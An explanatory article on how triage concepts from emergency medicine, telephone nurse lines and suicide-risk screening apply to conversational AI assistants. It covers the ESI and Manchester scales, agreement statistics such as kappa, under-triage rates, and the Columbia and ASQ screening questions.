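# Risk triage for general-purpose conversational assistants: categories, urgency levels, reliability and routing

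## What does it mean to triage a conversation?

Triage means sorting people by how soon they need help, without first diagnosing them. Military surgeons began the practice, and American emergency departments adopted it in the 1950s. General-purpose conversational AI systems open to the public, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini (called "assistants" here), now face a similar task, because people tell them about suicidal thoughts, threats, drug use, delusions and physical symptoms.

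Suppose someone writes to an assistant late in the evening, "I took my pills and now I just want to sleep." The assistant can't tell from this message alone whether the person took their usual nightly tablet and is lying awake, mixed a prescription with alcohol and is growing dangerously drowsy, or took an overdose.

Any reply implies how urgent the message is, even if it doesn't say so. Tips about dimming the lights imply that self-care is enough. Advice to call a pharmacist in the morning implies that the problem can wait about twelve hours. Asking "How many did you take, and when?" implies a possible emergency, though one that can wait for another message. Even a refusal to discuss medication implies low urgency if it doesn't direct the person to other help. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) make the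 more general point that an answer to a health question often works as a disposition, a recommended next step with a time attached, whether or not it states one.

### Diagnosis, screening and prediction

Triage requires only enough information to decide how soon a patient should be seen, which can be less than a diagnosis requires. Nurses who see a patient fighting for breath do not have to know whether the cause is asthma, a blood clot or an allergy before they move that patient to the front. Trouble breathing is a discriminator, a single sign that decides the urgency level. The *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), the Emergency Nurses Association's manual for the five-level scale that most American emergency departments use, tells nurses that the likelihood of discharge has no bearing on the level. Some patients at the most urgent level have low blood sugar or severe alcohol intoxication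 and go home after treatment.

The separation suits assistants, which have even less to diagnose with. In *Identifying critical areas for safer mental health chatbot interactions*, Bolpagni, Fietta and colleagues asked 52 experts, nearly all in Italy and most of them clinical psychologists, what a mental health chatbot should watch for. The panel replaced disorders with symptoms, changing "depressive disorders" to "depressive symptoms", for example. The experts reasoned that diagnosis takes integrative judgement, while a chatbot can at most pick up signs of distress in language. They also separated suicidal thoughts from suicidal intention and attempts, because the two call for different responses even though a diagnosis of depression would cover both.

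Screening starts with people who have not complained of anything. A clinic that gives every patient the same depression questionnaire is screening, and a positive result means that the patient needs a fuller assessment, but does not show whether they need it tonight or next month. An assistant's task has elements of both screening and triage. As in screening, the assistant checks everything it receives, including many messages about recipes and spreadsheets, but it must also decide how urgent the few concerning ones are.

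A prediction is about who will come to harm over the following weeks or years, but a triage decision can be right about someone who never does, sometimes because the help arrived. It can also be right to treat a man's chest pain as urgent when he turns out to have strained a muscle, because his symptoms on arrival were compatible with a heart attack. Outcomes alone are therefore a poor standard for judging triage. *Are 5-level triage systems improved by using a symptom based approach?*, a Danish cohort study, notes that there is no consensus on what true urgency is, so researchers validate triage scales against selected indicators instead. Every error rate for triage depends on the reference standard the researchers chose.

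One might object that "triage" is the wrong word for what an assistant does. According to *Emergency Department Triage Scales and Their Components*, a systematic review, triage is unnecessary where there is no queue. *Exploring the concept and structure of obstetric triage* cites a stricter test from Iserson and colleagues, which requires at least moderately scarce resources, a health professional who examines each patient, and a triage officer who follows a set system. An assistant can answer all its users at once, and no health professional examines them.

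The objection has some force, but the queue is less central to triage than it seems. Even in hospitals, nurses are supposed to ignore it when they rate urgency. The Emergency Nurses Association changed the wording of its scale because nurses had been assigning levels according to free beds instead of the patient's condition. Telephone triage, which has no waiting room, is also a closer model for triaging a conversation. Anytime Pediatrics' *Triage Program Overview* quotes the American nursing academy's definition, in which the nurse identifies the nature and urgency of the caller's needs and then determines a disposition. This describes the assistant's task well, although no nurse is involved. Scarcity matters later, when a user needs an ambulance or a crisis counsellor, because both are limited.

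### Content moderation answers a different question

Most of the classifiers that companies already run over conversations with assistants do content moderation, which means they check whether a text falls into a category that a policy restricts. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the documentation for the company's public moderation service, lists 13 categories, including harassment, sexual content, violence and three kinds of self-harm content. It lists none for medical emergencies, psychosis or intoxication. The model gives each category a score between 0 and 1, based on its confidence that the input contains such content. A violence score of 0.9 means that the text or image very probably depicts violence, but it doesn't indicate how soon anyone needs help.

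The documentation's example is a single frame from a war film, which the model flags with a violence score of about 0.86 although nobody is in danger. The message about pills is the reverse case. Its sender may need an ambulance, but a moderator applying the written categories would have no reason to flag it, because it doesn't promote or describe self-harm or state an intention to do it.

Other moderation systems share this design. *Llama Guard* (2023) introduced a classifier from Meta that uses a taxonomy of risks and guidelines separating encouraged from discouraged outputs. Microsoft's *Harm categories* describes a service that flags and rates "objectionable content". These systems classify the text. OpenAI's category for self-harm intent comes closest to describing the person, because it covers a speaker who is engaging in self-harm or intends to. But it includes both someone with a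 long-standing eating disorder and someone in the middle of a suicide attempt, who need help on very different timescales.

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, ran three moderation systems on 258 counselling transcripts. OpenAI's system flagged 2% as unsafe, Google's ShieldGemma 1% and Llama Guard 3 28%. About nine in ten of Llama Guard's flags fell under "Specialized Advice", a category that treats professional medical, legal or financial advice as unsafe, so most of its flags were for the counselling itself. The researchers labelled harmful content and bad counselling but not urgency, so the experiment does not measure missed emergencies. Flag rates on the same conversations differed by a factor of 28, largely because of what each system's rules cover.

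The two tasks overlap most on suicide, the subject that moderation covers best. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) tested a filter built to detect a crisis and name its type. For that study, two licensed clinicians reviewed 794 messages about suicide and self-harm from a content-safety dataset and kept 93% of the original labels. They changed 26 from safe to unsafe and 29 from unsafe to safe. A moderation flag can reasonably serve as a risk signal, meaning anything in a conversation that suggests someone may come to harm or cause it. OpenAI suggests that developers use flags to send cases to human reviewers, but someone or something still has to decide how long the person can wait.

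### What an assistant can observe

Under the Emergency Severity Index, emergency nurses first use their senses to assess the patient's appearance, effort of breathing, pulse, and the colour, temperature and moisture of the skin. These signs alone may show that someone needs immediate treatment. Nurses then take measurements, and reconsider a less urgent rating if an adult has a heart rate above 100, takes more than 20 breaths a minute or has blood oxygen below 92%. They also check what patients report against what they see, so a claim of severe pain counts when observation supports it. For mental health, *Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs* (2025) lists agitation, disorganised speech, flat expression and sudden withdrawal among the things clinicians watch for, alongside past suicide attempts and formal screening tools.

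Little of this reaches an assistant through a text box.

| | Triage nurse in a hospital | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Vital signs | Measures them | Has only readings that the user reports |
| Sight of the person | Direct | None, beyond any photo or video the user shares |
| Location | Known | Usually unknown or approximate |
| Records and relatives | Can often consult both | Has what the user chooses to tell, and sometimes earlier chats |
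| Power to send help | Can call a doctor or claim a bed at once | Can urge the user to seek help and give contact details |
| Time with the person | Minutes | Any hour, for as long as the user keeps writing |

The loss matters more in some risk domains, or kinds of danger, than in others. Weilnhammer and colleagues note that general medicine can often rely on vital signs and laboratory results, while psychiatric urgency has to be inferred from reported thoughts, changes in functioning and context. A chatbot may be able to use what a person reports, but clinicians also draw on what relatives say, and some people in a psychiatric crisis do not know that they are ill. Bolpagni's panel dropped psychotic and manic symptoms from its list, despite their severity, because it judged that detecting them takes clinical observation beyond what a chatbot can do with text.

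The second-to-last row has a partial exception. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults name a friend or relative whom the company may notify if its automated systems and trained reviewers detect a serious concern. A triage nurse can still do much more, such as asking a colleague for a bed for a level-1 patient and getting one.

Assistants instead have time and, often, the user's candour. Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) observe in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* that many people regard assistants as immediate and non-judgmental. A person in a manic episode may spend hours describing a grandiose business plan to an assistant without mentioning health. The plan itself is then the sign of the episode, and a hospital nurse would normally see it only after somebody had brought the person in.

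Triage should sort whole conversations because, as Areias and colleagues put it, risk rarely surfaces in a single message. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how an ordinary or ambiguous request can take on a different meaning after earlier signs of distress. It also describes how the company now keeps short factual notes on serious safety concerns, for a limited time, so that a warning in one conversation can inform the next. If the sender of the message about pills had spent the previous hour writing about jet lag, the bedtime interpretation would be by far the most likely, but if they had spent it saying goodbye, the message would be an emergency.

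Longer conversations also contain more exaggeration, metaphor and accounts of crises long past, all of which can trigger false alarms. Experts do not always agree on where the risk begins. Five psychologists who labelled conversations for Areias and colleagues usually marked it at the same message, but when they disagreed, their marks were about two messages apart on average.

### Measuring errors and agreement

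Under-triage means giving a case a lower urgency level than it needs, and over-triage means giving it a higher one. Both are judged against a reference level, typically set by a panel of clinicians. The rates also depend on the denominator. If 20 of 1,000 callers have an emergency and a service tells 5 of those 20 to wait, it has under-triaged 25% of emergencies and 0.5% of callers. Weilnhammer and colleagues use the stricter measure, with only emergencies in the denominator.

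Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test or rule detects. For emergencies, it equals 100% minus the under-triage rate, which gives 75% in the example. Specificity is the share of non-cases that the rule leaves unflagged. Areias and colleagues built a safety layer that checks conversations for risk of self-harm or harm to others. It caught 92% of the risky conversations (a sensitivity of 0.92) and raised a false alarm on 15% of the safe ones (a specificity of 0.85).

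A reviewer can judge how far to trust a flag from the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are true cases. It depends on sensitivity and specificity, but also on the base rate, which is how common true cases are among everyone assessed. Areias and colleagues used 662 simulated conversations, of which 499 contained risk. With that mix, about 95% of flags would be right. Such cases are uncommon among ordinary users, as OpenAI notes. If one conversation in a hundred contained risk, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 92 true flags and 1,485 false ones in every 10,000 conversations, a positive predictive value of about 6%.

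Kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond chance. Suppose two clinicians read the same 100 messages and each mark 10 as urgent.

| | Rater B: urgent | Rater B: not urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: urgent | 5 | 5 |
| Rater A: not urgent | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 5 + 85 = 90 messages, so raw agreement is 90%. But two people who each marked 10 messages at random would often agree too. Both would say "urgent" with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and "not urgent" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which makes 0.82 in all. Kappa divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that was available:

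kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa depends heavily on how common each category is. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives an example in which two examiners agree on 53 of 60 eyes, or 88%. Kappa is 0.18 when nearly all the shared ratings are "yes" and 0.77 when they are evenly split between "yes" and "no".

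Some statisticians regard this as a defect. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, recommend a different statistic, AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and stays close to the raw figure. On the 100 messages above, it comes to 0.88. When Areias and colleagues measured their psychologists' agreement message by message, AC1 was also 0.88, but Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa, was only 0.60. Lower figures like those from kappa and alpha are arguably more useful for triage. In the example, at least one of the two clinicians called 15 messages urgent, but they agreed on only 5 of those. A statistic near 0.9 obscures that disagreement because it mostly reflects the 85 easy cases.

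Weighted kappa, which is used for scales with ordered levels, gives partial credit for near misses, so rating an emergency one level too low reduces the score less than rating it routine. The penalty grows in proportion to the number of levels between the two ratings (linear weights) or to the square of that number (quadratic weights).

Giving partial credit for near misses can make a scale look more reliable than it is. Mirhaghi (2015), in *Comment on Alquraini et al*, argues that weighted kappa understates one-level disagreements, and that the wide disagreements it does penalize have little effect on the result because very urgent and very minor cases are rare. One level can be the difference between an ambulance and an appointment two days later, so it is safer to read weighted and unweighted kappa together. Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*,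 report both for two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology who graded the severity of 94 chat messages. The trainees chose the same grade for 59 messages (63%), with an unweighted kappa of 0.51 and a weighted kappa of 0.68.

Weilnhammer and colleagues got nearly the same result from a different set-up. Fifty clinicians sorted 112 vignettes (short written cases) into four urgency levels, and any two who rated the same case agreed 63% of the time (kappa 0.50). For 48 of the vignettes, the ratings clustered on two neighbouring levels, with neither clearly more common. The researchers accepted either level as correct for those cases when they scored assistants against the clinicians.

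## How do hospitals and telephone lines sort medical urgency, and do their staff agree?

Hospital emergency departments in many countries sort patients into five urgency levels. The best-known scales come from the United States, Manchester, Canada and Australia, and in each a nurse picks the level soon after the patient arrives. Nurses using the American scale work through the same four questions for every patient, while those using the Manchester system first choose a chart for the patient's main complaint.

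### The Emergency Severity Index

Two emergency physicians, Richard Wuerz and David Eitel, developed the American scale in 1998. It runs from level 1, the most urgent, to level 5, the least urgent. The Emergency Nurses Association's handbook sets out four decision points, A to D, which the nurse must work through in order.

At decision point A, the nurse asks whether the patient needs an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as help with breathing or an injection for a severe allergic reaction. If so, the nurse assigns level 1 and stops there. An urgent brain scan doesn't count, because it is a test and not a treatment.

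Decision point B is for patients who could deteriorate quickly. The nurse assigns level 2 if the situation is high-risk or the patient is newly confused, lethargic, or in severe pain or distress. Examples include signs of a stroke, a fever during chemotherapy and active suicidal intent. A pain score of 7 out of 10 or more is a reason to consider level 2, but a patient with a simple fracture who rates the pain at 10 can wait with ice and painkillers. Equally severe pain from a kidney stone or a sickle cell crisis puts the patient at level 2.

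Patients who get past decision points A and B are probably stable. At point C, the nurse estimates how many kinds of hospital resources each patient will use. Patients who need none are level 5, those who need one are level 4, and those who need two or more are level 3. Several blood tests count as one resource because they are all laboratory work, but a blood test and a chest X-ray count as two. Tablets and crutches don't count. Levels 3 to 5 therefore reflect workload more than danger, so an assistant has little use for them.

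Decision point D is a safety check on the lower levels. The nurse looks at the heart rate, breathing rate and blood oxygen, and considers a more urgent level if any of them is abnormal.

A patient's level on the index gives their place in the order of treatment, but the index sets no maximum wait. A level-2 patient should not have to wait, though the association accepts that some will in a crowded department.

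### The Manchester Triage System

In 1994, a group of senior emergency doctors and nurses in Manchester set out to agree on a common triage standard, because local hospitals were using different colours, letters and numbers for urgency, with different waiting times. *Emergency Triage* (Mackway-Jones, Marsden and Windle, 2006) describes the resulting system. The nurse chooses one of 50 charts, such as "Chest pain", "Headache" or "Unwell adult". Each chart lists discriminators by urgency level, and the nurse works down from the most urgent. The first discriminator that applies to the patient determines the urgency level, which sets the longest time the patient should wait for a clinician.

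The Canadian scale also sets a maximum wait for each level. *Performance of triage systems in emergency care* (Zachariasse, van der Hagen and colleagues, 2019) lists these limits, which differ from Manchester's at every level except the first.

| Level | Manchester name | Manchester limit | Canadian limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Immediate | 0 minutes | 0 minutes |
| 2 | Very urgent | 10 minutes | 15 minutes |
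| 3 | Urgent | 60 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 4 | Standard | 120 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 5 | Non-urgent | 240 minutes | 120 minutes |

A "level 3" patient may wait twice as long under one scale as under another. Mackway-Jones and colleagues admit that politics influences the target times as much as medicine does, particularly at the lower levels. Canadian nurses assign a level using a list of presenting signs and symptoms. The Australasian scale also has five levels with time limits, and Australia requires its use.

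The Manchester group decided against having nurses aim for a diagnosis. A triage encounter is too short to make an accurate one, and a diagnosis would not determine how urgent the case is anyway, since a sprained ankle can cause severe pain in one person and none in another.

General discriminators, such as a threat to life, heavy bleeding, severe pain or reduced consciousness, appear on many charts, and each leads to the same urgency level wherever it appears. Specific discriminators, such as "cardiac pain", appear only on the few charts where they are relevant. Because the general ones recur, a patient who feels unwell with a headache and a stiff neck should get the same priority whether the nurse opens the "Unwell adult", "Neck pain" or "Headache" chart.

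Many charts also have a "risk limit", a line below which the nurse may not place a patient until all the necessary checks are complete. On the chart for a crying baby, the line runs between "very urgent" and "urgent". A nurse cannot rate the baby as only "urgent" before looking for a rash that stays dark under pressure, a possible sign of blood poisoning. The rule stops nurses from treating an unanswered question as a reassuring answer, and it would be a sensible default for an assistant, which knows only what a user has chosen to mention.

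### One case of chest pain

A 58-year-old man has had a heavy pain in the centre of his chest for half an hour. The pain spreads to his left arm and he is sweating, but he speaks in full sentences, and his pulse and blood pressure are normal.

At decision point A of the Emergency Severity Index, the nurse finds that the patient needs no lifesaving intervention. At B, the nurse recognises active chest pain that could come from a blocked heart artery, which the index lists as an example of a high-risk situation. This puts him at level 2, so the nurse doesn't need to count resources.

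Under the Manchester system, the nurse opens the "Chest pain" chart. The top level lists a compromised airway, inadequate breathing and shock, and the patient has none of these. The next level includes "cardiac pain", which the book defines as classically a severe, dull, gripping or heavy pain in the centre of the chest that radiates to the left arm or neck. This makes him "very urgent", and he should see a clinician within 10 minutes.

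The two scales treat the patient differently if his pain is instead moderate, sharp and worse when he breathes in. The Manchester chart has a line for this, "pleuritic pain", which makes him "urgent" with a limit of 60 minutes. The American scale has no such line, so the nurse has to judge whether the situation is high-risk. A nurse who thinks of a blood clot in the lung will choose level 2, while one who suspects a chest infection will expect blood tests and an X-ray, and choose level 3.

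### Triage by telephone

A nurse on the telephone cannot see the caller, just as an assistant cannot see its user. *Emergency Triage*, the telephone version of the Manchester method, describes telephone triage as inherently riskier than face-to-face triage (Marsden, Newton and colleagues, 2016). Correct information may be hard to obtain, and many of the signs clinicians rely on are missing.

Protocols compensate by asking for facts that a caller can report. TriageLogic's *Chest Pain* (2015) is an American protocol for nurses who take calls to doctors' offices. It groups its questions by recommended action, starting with the reasons to call an ambulance at once. These include struggling for each breath, having passed out, and chest pain that has lasted more than five minutes in anyone over 50, or in anyone over 30 with a risk factor such as diabetes or smoking. The 58-year-old qualifies on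 his age and the duration alone, so the nurse doesn't have to decide whether his pain sounds cardiac. He would still qualify if he described the pain as sharp instead of heavy.

This rule leads to over-referral. Suppose a 52-year-old calls about a mild ache in the chest that began this morning. Under the rule, the nurse should send an ambulance. A hospital using the Manchester chart would place the same person at the "standard" level, with a wait of up to two hours, if their pulse was normal and they had no serious heart history. Much of the extra caution comes from the fact that the nurse cannot take a pulse over the telephone, and an assistant cannot take one either.

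The telephone version of the Manchester system keeps the charts and discriminators but reduces the five levels to four outcomes: face-to-face care now, soon or later, and self-care. Each comes with advice, from lifesaving measures while help is on the way to looking after oneself at home. Hospital patients need only a priority because they are already at the place of care. A caller also needs to know where to go, and in the most urgent cases the service has to arrange transport. Marsden and colleagues therefore link each priority to a place of care and a timescale.

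Ambulance services in Britain have used this method since 2006, at first to reassess callers and, from 2012, to assess them initially. England's NHS 111 line, for urgent problems that are not clearly life-threatening, replaces more of the judgement with a script. Most of its call handlers are not clinicians. They read out questions from a computer program that leads to a disposition, and nurses and other clinicians are available for some calls.

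The developers of the Manchester telephone method describe its safety record as "superb", but they are judging their own work, and safety over the telephone is hard to measure. A telephone service may never learn what happened to a caller it told to stay at home, whereas a hospital can see what happens to a patient in its waiting room. An assistant's developer would know even less, because a user can stop writing.

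### Agreement between nurses

Researchers usually test whether nurses agree by giving them written cases, so that everyone works from the same facts. *Emergency Department Triage Scales and Their Components* collected studies published up to early 2009, and the levels of agreement in them vary widely.

| Scale | Raters and cases | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian | 10 nurses and 10 doctors, 50 written cases | 0.80 (weighted) |
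| Canadian | 423 nurses in Sweden, 18 written cases | 0.46 (unweighted) |
| Canadian, with a software version | 73 nurses, 693 real patients | 0.20 (unweighted) |
| Manchester | 55 nurses in the Netherlands, 50 written cases | 0.48 (unweighted) |

The kappas in the first two rows differ partly because only the first is weighted. In the Swedish results, agreement was 85% for the most urgent level and 65% for the least urgent, but between 32% and 40% for the three in the middle. By contrast, when 31 Australian nurses rated ten cases on their own country's scale, agreement was highest at level 3 (79%) and lowest at level 5 (39%). The reviewers judged the evidence on agreement to be limited for one scale and insufficient or absent for all the others.

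More recent figures for children look better. Ebrahimi, Mirhaghi and colleagues (2020), in *Are Pediatric Triage Systems Reliable in the Emergency Department?*, pooled 13 studies and found a weighted kappa of 0.81 for the Emergency Severity Index, 0.76 for Manchester, 0.57 for the Canadian scale and 0.25 for the Australasian one. The ranking is fragile because the Manchester figure comes from a single Dutch study and two studies account for much of the Emergency Severity Index's lead.

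Nurses can also agree on the wrong level. The Emergency Nurses Association cites studies in which nurses using its scale chose the correct level 59% of the time. At decision point B, where they must recognise a high-risk situation without a fixed list of signs, they were correct about 43% of the time.

### The chart matters less than the discriminator

*Reliability analysis of the Manchester Triage System* (de Souza, Chianca and colleagues, 2018) examined each step of the triage decision separately. The researchers sent 28 written cases to Brazilian nurses trained in the system, and 361 of them answered. For each case, the nurses chose a chart, a discriminator and an urgency level, which the researchers compared with the answer key from the training course. Later, 153 of the nurses rated the cases again.

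| Choice | Average correct, out of 28 | Kappa with the answer key | Kappa with the nurse's own earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart | 20.6 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Discriminator | 16.4 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Urgency level | 21.7 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

The discriminator was the hardest choice. Nurses often picked a different one the second time, and those with less than a year of experience did worst. But the discriminator also mattered more than the chart for getting the urgency level right. The number of discriminators a nurse got right explained 77% of the variation (R²) in how many urgency levels the nurse got right, while the number of correct charts explained only 16%.

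Nurses got more levels right than discriminators partly because of how the system is designed. Each discriminator on a chart belongs to one level, so a nurse who picks the right discriminator has almost certainly picked the right level too. But a nurse can also reach the right level with the wrong discriminator. On the chest pain chart, for example, a nurse who chooses "severe pain" where the key has "cardiac pain" still arrives at "very urgent".

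The absolute figures probably overstate how well nurses triage. Only about 6% of those invited took part. The cases came from the training programme, so some nurses may have seen them before, and the researchers had kept only cases in which three specialists agreed that the clues were clear. Even so, nurses rated "very urgent" cases as less urgent than they were 27% of the time.

Designers of triage categories should spend less effort on the boundaries between categories and more on the questions inside them. The message "I took my pills and now I just want to sleep" could fit under self-harm, intoxication or physical illness. If all three categories include the same questions about how much the person took, when, and whether they are hard to wake or struggling to breathe, a mistaken label does little harm. The wording of those questions deserves the most testing, because trained nurses disagreed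 about which discriminator applied even with a printed definition in front of them.

Categories still matter where a dangerous condition can appear under an unexpected heading. A heart attack sometimes causes pain in the jaw. The Manchester chart for dental problems lists severe pain, bleeding and fever, but not "cardiac pain", so a patient whose heart attack causes a moderate ache in the jaw could wait an hour if the nurse uses that chart. The general discriminators reduce the harm from choosing the wrong chart, but they can't replace a specific question that the chart lacks.

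### How often triage is wrong

To find out how many emergencies nurses miss, researchers compare triage levels with what happened to patients afterwards. They usually count the top two levels as "urgent" and the rest as "not urgent".

Zachariasse and colleagues (2019) reviewed 66 studies of 33 triage systems. Results varied so much between studies that the reviewers declined to calculate an average, and none of the three systems they could compare (the American, Canadian and Manchester scales) was clearly better than the others. Two-thirds of the studies had a high risk of bias in at least one respect. Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index*, pooled results from 27 studies and about 511,000 patients, although sensitivity in the individual studies ranged from 46% to 100%. They concluded that nurses using the index miss about one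 in five critically ill patients, which they considered reasonable for a quick sorting tool but unacceptable if nobody reassesses the patients rated as low-risk.

The largest study, *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023), examined 5.3 million adult visits between 2016 and 2020 to 21 emergency departments at Kaiser Permanente, a health system in northern California. The researchers wrote rules that used each patient's electronic record to work out which treatments and resources the patient had received, and from that the correct triage level. When clinicians checked 200 records by hand, they agreed with the rules in 96% of cases.

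By this measure, nurses under-triaged 3.3% of visits and over-triaged 28.9%. The under-triage rate is low only because most visitors were not critically ill. Among patients who later needed critical treatment, nurses had placed 34% at level 3 or below. Some of these patients needed clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke or a ventilator for a severe infection.

| Study | What counted as truly urgent | Sensitivity in adults |
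|---|---|---|
| Zachariasse and colleagues, American and Manchester scales | Admission to intensive care | 58% to 88% |
| Wandl and colleagues, American scale | Death soon after triage | 82% |
| Wandl and colleagues, American scale | Admission to intensive care | 82% |
| Sax and colleagues, American scale | Critical treatment or outcome | 66% |

In California, rates of under-triage varied threefold between hospitals. After adjustment for other differences, the risk of under-triage was 18% higher for Black patients than for White patients, and 30% higher for people who took insulin or a similar diabetes drug. About half of the patients whom nurses placed at level 3 but who then needed certain critical drugs received concentrated sugar solution, the treatment for dangerously low blood sugar. Nurses might have caught many of these cases by asking about diabetes medicines, and an assistant could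 ask the same question just as easily. The study tested version 4 of the index. The association released version 5 in 2023 with more emphasis on abnormal vital signs, so the current error rate may differ.

Researchers have also tested assistants on written medical cases, but most of the figures above come from real patients, whose stories are less tidy.

### Why there is no true measure of urgency

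*Validity of the Manchester Triage System in emergency care* (Zachariasse, Seiger and colleagues, 2017) shows how much these error rates depend on the definition of "urgent". The study covered 288,663 patients at two Dutch hospitals and one Portuguese one. For adults at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, sensitivity was 80% when "urgent" meant death in the emergency department or admission to intensive care. A broader standard, devised by a panel of specialists, also included badly abnormal vital signs, unconsciousness, emergency surgery within four hours and admission to a high-care ward. Against that standard, sensitivity for the same patients and nurses' decisions was 47%.

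The Portuguese hospital scored 87% on the broader standard, but it had no data on emergency surgery or high-care admissions. Some of its hardest cases may therefore not have been counted, and gaps like this can make a hospital's triage look better than it is.

Death and admission are popular standards because hospitals record them reliably, and most patients who die in the emergency department or go to intensive care did need help quickly. But some urgent patients neither die nor are admitted, and some patients who die didn't need urgent care. A person with a severe allergic reaction may be minutes from death, receive an injection and go home that evening. Someone in the last weeks of a terminal illness may die in hospital even though waiting an hour on arrival would have made no difference. Mirhaghi (2025), in *Comment on van wegen et al*, discusses a comparison in which 12.4% of the patients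 rated least urgent on a Dutch scale died in hospital, against 6.3% with the Manchester system and 0.8% with the American index. The researchers who made the comparison took this as a sign that the American index carries less risk of under-triage. They may be right, but the percentages alone can't confirm it, because deaths during a hospital stay include people who were dying slowly when they arrived.

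Admission also depends on the hospital. In the studies the 2019 review compared, the share of patients admitted ranged from 5% to 62%. A frail patient who lives alone may be admitted with a problem for which a younger one would be sent home. Triage may even influence the outcome researchers use to judge it, because a doctor who sees "level 2" on a chart may order more tests and keep the patient longer.

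A strict standard can make correct triage count as an error. *The Diagnostic Evaluation of the SINEH Cardiopulmonary Triage Scale* examined 145 emergency patients with chest pain or breathlessness, and counted high urgency as correct only if the patient went to a coronary or intensive care unit. By that standard, nurses using the Emergency Severity Index over-triaged 65.5% of the patients. Yet half of the group had a blocked or narrowed heart artery, and nurses using the index are supposed to put suspected cases at level 2 before the diagnosis is known.

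The Manchester group tried to avoid using outcomes by drawing up a list of "sentinel diagnoses" that would show afterwards whether the triage had been right. It gave up because even the final diagnosis could not reliably show how urgent a patient had been on arrival. Panels of clinicians can judge urgency directly from the facts available at the time, but their disagreements then make the standard itself less reliable.

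Outcome-based standards work worst for patients whose danger is not physical. When Sax and colleagues checked their rules by hand, the disagreements involved pain, long consultations and psychosocial problems, which hospital records capture poorly. Their rules count a level-2 patient as over-triaged if the visit used fewer than two kinds of resources, and a specialist consultation does not count as one. They would therefore count a suicidal patient as over-triaged if the nurse rightly assigned level 2 and the patient then had one blood test, talked to a psychiatrist for two hours and went home safely.

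## How do clinicians grade suicide and self-harm risk, and what can the grades predict?

Hospital triage scales contain little about suicide. The American index lists active suicidal intent as a reason to assign level 2, but the nurse still has to find out whether a patient has it. Clinicians use separate sets of questions for this, and some turn the answers into a grade of low, moderate or high risk. A clinician can use the grade to decide what a person needs tonight, or to predict whether they will die by suicide in the coming months or years. The evidence against these predictions is strong, but much of it doesn't apply to deciding what someone needs tonight.

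### The Columbia scale

The Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale is a structured interview about suicidal thoughts and behaviour. Its original purpose was to assess both in clinical trials (Posner, Brown and colleagues, 2011, *The Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale*). The full version covers how severe, frequent and hard to control the thoughts are, what the person has done, and how much physical harm any attempt caused.

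A shorter screening version has six questions. The first five are about increasingly serious thoughts in the past month, and the sixth is about behaviour. The grades below are from the scale's general guidelines, as reported in *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale Screen Version* (Bjureberg, Dahlin and colleagues, 2022). The last column is from *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2022), a form for outpatient clinics.

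| | The question asks about | Grade if yes | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wishing to be dead, or to fall asleep and never wake | Low | Mental health referral |
| 2 | Thoughts of killing oneself | Low | Mental health referral |
| 3 | Thoughts about how to do it | Moderate | Mental health referral |
| 4 | Some intention of acting on the thoughts | High | Mental health consultation and safety precautions |
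| 5 | A plan, at least partly worked out, and an intention to carry it out | High | Mental health consultation and safety precautions |
| 6 | An attempt, or preparations for one, in the past three months | High | Mental health consultation and safety precautions |

Everyone answers questions 1, 2 and 6, and people who answer "yes" to question 2 also answer questions 3, 4 and 5. Even people who deny suicidal thoughts are therefore asked whether they have done anything to end their lives. The most serious "yes" sets the grade. Suppose a man has wished he were dead, has thought about killing himself and has considered how, but says he would never act on it and never has. His grade is moderate. If he then mentions that he wrote a farewell letter last month, his answer to question 6 raises the grade to high.

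The largest step is between questions 3 and 4, where thoughts become intentions. Posner and colleagues found that adolescents who had ever had suicidal thoughts with some intent were four times as likely to later attempt suicide as those with current suicidal thoughts or higher depression scores.

The outpatient form has three grades but only two responses, because low and moderate grades lead to the same referral. Other organisations set their own rules. Columbia Lighthouse Project's *A Unique Suicide Risk Screening Tool* offers many examples of triage documents from hospitals, military services and prisons. It describes the answers to the screening questions as one input to decisions about hospital care or counselling, alongside factors such as how recent the suicidal thoughts are.

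The bottom grade is called "low risk", but someone can receive it after saying that they have thought about killing themselves. Bjureberg and colleagues studied 18,684 patients at Stockholm's only psychiatric emergency department, where staff used the screen at intake. Doctors admitted 28% of the low-risk group straight away, almost the same as the 30% admitted from the moderate group, compared with 51% of the high group. Many patients in the low group presumably needed admission for other reasons, such as psychosis.

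### Four questions, or two

The Ask Suicide-Screening Questions, or ASQ, come from the US National Institute of Mental Health. *Combining Machine Learning Models and Screening to Enhance Suicide Risk Identification* lists the first four questions. Staff ask whether the patient has recently wished to die, has recently felt that they would be better off dead, has thought about killing themselves in the past week, and has ever attempted suicide. Any "yes" prompts a fifth question, about suicidal thoughts at that moment. Patients who say they are having such thoughts are classed as "acute positive", the more urgent category, and the rest as "non-acute positive".

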